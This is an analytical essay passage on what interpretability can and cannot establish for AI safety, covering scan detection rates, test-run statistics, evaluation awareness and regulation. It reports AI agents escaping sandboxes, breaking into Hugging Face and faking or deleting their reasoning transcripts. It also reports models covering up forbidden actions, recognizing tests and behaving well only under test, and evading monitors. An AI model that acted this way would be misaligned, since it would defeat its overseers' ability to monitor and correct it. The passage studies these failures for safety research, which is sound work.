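| Autoencoders with a fixed number of features per layer | Slower |
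| Testing every connection separately | Faster |
| Autoencoders that keep the error fixed | Unknown, but larger models need more features |
| Human hours per explained prompt | Not measured |
| Share of prompts with a satisfying account | Not measured |
| Number of distinct behaviors to explain | Not measured |

The first three rows follow from counting operations, assuming that training text grows in proportion to the number of weights. They measure the computation needed to produce a candidate explanation, and the tests of faithfulness showed that a candidate produced with little computation can be wrong. The published scaling laws do not settle the fourth row. Gao and colleagues established that larger models need larger autoencoders, but not that the computation these autoencoders require grows faster than the computation used to train the model.

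The last row, which may matter most, shows that 1% of the computation used to train GPT-3 is enough for more than a million gradient searches of 100 short prompts each. Under the same assumption about training text, 1% of the training computation for a model with ten times as many weights would allow ten times as many searches. If the number of behaviors worth explaining grows more slowly than the number of weights, computation won't be the obstacle to searching for a circuit for each of them. If it grows faster, 1% of training computation will eventually be too little to search for them one by one.

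Nobody knows how to count behaviors, partly because it is unclear where one ends and another begins. Each search also has to start with a behavior someone has thought of and prompts that bring it out, so even unlimited searches could miss a behavior nobody suspects.

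## What a safety guarantee would need from interpretability

How much interpretation a developer needs depends on what it wants to claim about a model. The developer can show that a model contains a mechanism for deceiving its users by finding one, but showing that there is no such mechanism requires accounting for everything in the model. Many safety claims require less than that, because the developer only has to show that something bad is very unlikely.

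| Claim | What would establish it | Main expense |
|---|---|---|
| The model contains a mechanism for X | One example that passes a test | Finding a promising candidate |
| The chance of X is below p | Enough representative runs, or a sound estimate from the weights | Very small values of p |
| The model contains no mechanism for X | An argument that covers every component and every input | The number of combinations |

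### Finding a mechanism and ruling one out

If auditors suspect that a model can tell when someone is testing it, they can look for a pattern of activations that appears during obvious tests and rarely elsewhere, suppress it, and see whether the model behaves differently. The test is the same whether the pattern came from an exhaustive search, a heuristic or a lucky guess. If 1% of 1,000 candidates are real and each test takes 200 runs, auditors will find about ten mechanisms in 200,000 runs. The theorems about minimum circuits matter little here, because a circuit with superfluous parts can still be good evidence that the model does something.

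If the same search finds nothing, the auditors learn much less. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a 2023 essay, criticizes enumerative safety, a proposal to list all of a model's features and inspect them for signs of dangerous abilities or intentions. Models store many concepts in combinations of neurons, so inspectors would have to consider every set of neurons, which the essay calls computationally intractable.

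Sparse autoencoders partly answer this objection by replacing the combinations with a list of features, but the list is incomplete. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the company had found over 30 million features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If so, someone who read all 30 million labels would have seen at most 3% of the model's concepts.

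Even a complete list of features might not show whether a model is safe. A feature that responds to guns may show only that the model can recognize guns. The 2023 essay also quotes the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who points out that a deceptive model might not be thinking about deception when someone inspects it. A robot that has only cleaned a factory has no plan for a jungle. Similarly, a model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan for doing so, but could form one if the chance came.

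Verifiers can prove that a network never behaves in an unwanted way on any input in a given region, but only after someone has expressed that behavior as a condition on the network's numerical values. This is easy for "the classifier changes its answer", but nobody knows how to do it for "the model deceives its user".

Interpretability is more useful for disproving claims that something is absent from a model. For example, developers sometimes train a model to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge and then check whether it answers questions about it less accurately. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined the neurons of models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous facts about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so someone who looked only at the models' scores could have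 concluded that it was gone.

### How much a clean scan should reassure us

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, made a similar point in his 2025 essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes him as optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little".

How little depends on how often the method finds a problem that is there. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden flaw, and a scan would find the flaw 42% of the time. That was the success rate of Anthropic's combined agents in 2025, when they looked for a flaw that researchers had planted. If the scan never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the probability of a flaw to

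(0.1 × 0.58) / (0.1 × 0.58 + 0.9) ≈ 6%.

A clean result from a scan that found 95% of flaws would lower the probability of a flaw to about 0.6%. If either scan finds a flaw, the probability rises to 100%. In practice there will be false alarms, but researchers can investigate each one, whereas a clean result gives them nothing to follow up.

To rely on a scan that finds no flaws, a developer would have to know how often the scan detects flaws that are present. The developer could measure this by planting flaws in test models and counting how many the scan finds. If it found all of them, the developer would need 59 such models to be 95% confident that the scan detects at least 95% of flaws of that kind, and 299 to be equally confident that it detects at least 99%. Planting flaws by fine-tuning takes far less computation than training new models from scratch. But flaws that arise during ordinary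 training may be harder to find than planted ones, so the measured rate may be too high.

### Bounding a one-in-a-million failure

A developer can also bound the probability of failure without looking inside the model at all. If each run fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, we need enough clean runs to make that chance at most 5%:

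(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

For a one-in-a-million failure, n is about three million runs. If one run fails, the developer needs about 4.7 million in total to support the same claim.

We can compare this with the computation used to train GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens. If each test run is 1,000 tokens long, and each token takes a third as much computation as in training, the comparison is as follows:

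| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Computation compared with training GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.0003% |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 0.3% |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 3.3 times |
| 1 in a trillion | 3 trillion | 3,300 times |

For failure rates below about one in 300 million, testing would take more computation than training did. Agents can use far more than 1,000 tokens on a task, so for them this would be true at much higher failure rates.

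A failure rate of one in a million may also be too high. If people have ten million conversations a day with a model, that rate means ten failures a day. To be confident that a model will cause less than one failure on average over its whole period of use, a developer needs about three times as many failure-free test runs as there will be real conversations. This standard is fairly lenient if the failure is a catastrophe, though it would be absurdly strict for a minor error.

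The calculation also assumes that the developer recognizes every failure and that the test runs resemble real use. If the grading program detects only half of all failures, the developer needs six million clean runs instead of three million. Clean runs on three million ordinary prompts also provide little evidence about what happens when an attacker searches for a prompt that causes a failure. To rule out such a prompt, the developer must again make a claim about every input.

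Most troubling, the model may behave well only because it recognizes the test. Three million clean runs would then put a bound on its failure rate in tests but not in use, and more runs of the same kind wouldn't help. Interpretability might help, either by revealing that the model recognizes tests or, if ARC's plan succeeds, by estimating the probability of failure from the weights.

### What interpretability found in 2026

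Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic looked for signs that the model recognized when it was being tested. It used a new tool that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The tool consists of two copies of the model under study, one trained to describe an activation in words and the other to reconstruct the activation from that description. Reinforcement learning rewards them for reconstructions close to the original. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) contrasts the tool with sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs, which produce complicated results that "don't speak for themselves".

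During the audit, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes recognized an evaluation without saying so. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of papers from May and June, reports that the tool detected this awareness more than 5% of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned it in writing, so people who read only its output would have seen no sign of it.

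The tool also flagged awareness in about 4% of control examples from ordinary use, so a rate just above 5% is weak evidence on its own. The measurements changed as predicted when researchers altered the model's internal representation of being tested and when they made the evaluations more realistic, which is stronger evidence for the finding.

The audit also helped explain why the model sometimes answered in Russian for no apparent reason, a problem that was already visible. The researchers used the descriptions to trace it to badly formatted training data. In a separate benchmark, AI agents had to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the tool did better than those without it, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

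These are all claims that something is present, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with independent methods. The checks were necessary because training directly rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true descriptions. A description that doesn't mention a test is therefore poor evidence that the model hasn't detected one. The tool also takes a lot of computation because it requires further training of two models that each start out as large as the one being explained.

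Simpler methods sometimes work better. Shone and Dunlap found that individual neurons, chosen without extra training, detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

Investigators of the most serious AI incident of 2026 apparently didn't use interpretability. In July, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to Henry's *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026), they relied on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning and on messages the agents had posted. Neither METR's 91-page report nor OpenAI's 51-page report contains the word "interpretability". METR couldn't run the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR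 that OpenAI's researchers couldn't either.

This case is evidence both for and against the need to look inside models. OpenAI reported that its usual monitoring of written reasoning, which wasn't running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. If so, reading what the agents wrote would have been enough. But the agents had also studied how to fake, edit or delete their transcripts. METR found successful small-scale changes in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and couldn't rule out having missed better ones.

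Written reasoning may also become less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's interpretability team at Anthropic is therefore working on monitors that read a model's activations directly. These monitors can already catch some problems that other monitoring misses, but they aren't reliable enough to be the main defense.

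The team also helps investigate misbehavior after it happens. Lindsey mentions cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real people's computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. The investigators wanted to know what the model was "thinking" and what had prompted its decisions. The answers can help a developer prevent a repeat, but they come too late to guarantee the safety of the model that misbehaved.

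### How far researchers would rely on it

In 2025, Amodei set out the most ambitious hope for interpretability, a "brain scan" for AI that would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power and weaknesses that let users get around a model's safeguards. Developers would scan a model, treat any problems with further training, and scan it again, much as doctors use an MRI. He said he would "bet strongly" on interpretability reaching this point within 5 to 10 years, and he set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

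A scan like this could miss problems, so it wouldn't prove that a model was safe. Amodei also hoped that looking inside models might let developers systematically block every way around the safeguards. Showing that they had done so would require a claim about every input, which is much harder to establish than a high detection rate.

Nanda is more skeptical that such a scan could be reliable. Henry reports that Nanda thinks no current line of research, including interpretability, will produce highly reliable safeguards against superintelligent systems. Interpretability is "not the one thing that will save us", but Nanda thinks it is worth the investment if it makes earlier systems safer. Amodei also wanted to combine scans with other methods, so the two differ mainly over whether a clean scan of a very advanced model could deserve much trust.

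In a 2025 essay, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued that neural networks are complex systems whose behavior people can't usefully reduce to small mechanisms. They noted that a model can take up a terabyte, while an explanation has to be short enough for a person to grasp. They recommended starting from high-level patterns spread across many neurons, such as those associated with honesty, and learning to detect and control them.

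Following this advice avoids the search for small circuits, so many of the hardness results don't apply. But proving that a network lacks something, such as dishonesty, is no easier. A detector for dishonesty can miss a kind that its designers never included in their examples, just as a list of circuits can leave out the relevant one.

In the same year, Google DeepMind's team moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks to solving problems that matter directly for safety, with progress measured by experiments on today's models. Nanda, Engels and colleagues described the change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cited Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence. Anthropic's researchers had suppressed internal patterns associated with being tested and then repeated the safety tests. The model misbehaved somewhat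 more often, so they learned that the original results had been too favorable without needing a complete account of the model.

A year later, Anthropic's team described a similar change. According to Lindsey, the team's main aim used to be a full understanding of how neural networks work. It now gives more weight to research that could affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Neither change shows that a full explanation is computationally out of reach. A team could reasonably make the same choice even if full explanations were only slow to find. Lindsey's reasons include the growing need to investigate misbehavior and monitor models that write down less of their reasoning. Still, two teams that once worked toward complete explanations now put more effort into claims that a few good examples can establish, while ARC has kept the more ambitious goal.

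Amodei's recent essays also suggest there is less time to wait for interpretability to mature. In September 2026, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI systems were beginning to speed up the development of their successors, which could outpace people's ability to understand and control them. He argued for slowing down, and thought that even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* said that whether developers lose control of a model depends on how well they can look inside it, but also on how carefully they train it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong.

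### Interpretability in laws and safety cases

In 2025, Amodei thought it was too early to require companies to scan their models, because it wasn't clear what such a law should require. He preferred requiring them to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before a release. His November 2026 proposal for legislation goes much further, but it doesn't make a proof from interpretability a condition of release. Its five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside companies, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and a slower pace of development.

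The European Union's AI Act and California's 2025 law on frontier AI both leave room for evidence from interpretability without treating it as decisive. The EU act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. The California law requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) argues that developers shouldn't gain new capabilities at the expense of people's ability to scrutinize AI. A rule based on that principle would protect the opportunity to inspect a model, which is easier to require than a particular result from the inspection.

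Some laws require explanations, but only of individual decisions. Amodei gives the example of mortgage lenders, who can't use models that nobody can interpret because they legally have to be able to explain their decision about each applicant.

The closest thing to a guarantee based on interpretability is a hypothetical component of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2024, Anthropic sketched three possible components for a future class of more capable models. One relied mainly on interpretability, another on monitoring and restricting the model, and the third on the incentives that training creates. Anthropic offered them as illustrations of what a developer might one day argue, not as finished cases for an existing model.

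Barez and colleagues treat interpretability as one method among many and warn that a partial or mistaken understanding can create false confidence. They list the question of when safety requires a mechanistic understanding at all as an open problem. But they think behavioral methods are not enough, because standard safety training and attempts to provoke bad behavior can both fail against a deceptive model.

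The value of combining methods depends on how often they miss the same dangerous models. Suppose behavioral tests miss 10% of dangerous models and a scan misses 58%. If the two fail independently, together they miss 5.8%. But if the scan also misses every dangerous model that the tests miss, together they still miss 10%. Training a model until the scan finds no problems could make this overlap more likely. Developers who count a clean scan as separate evidence in a safety case therefore also have to show that they didn't train the model to pass it.
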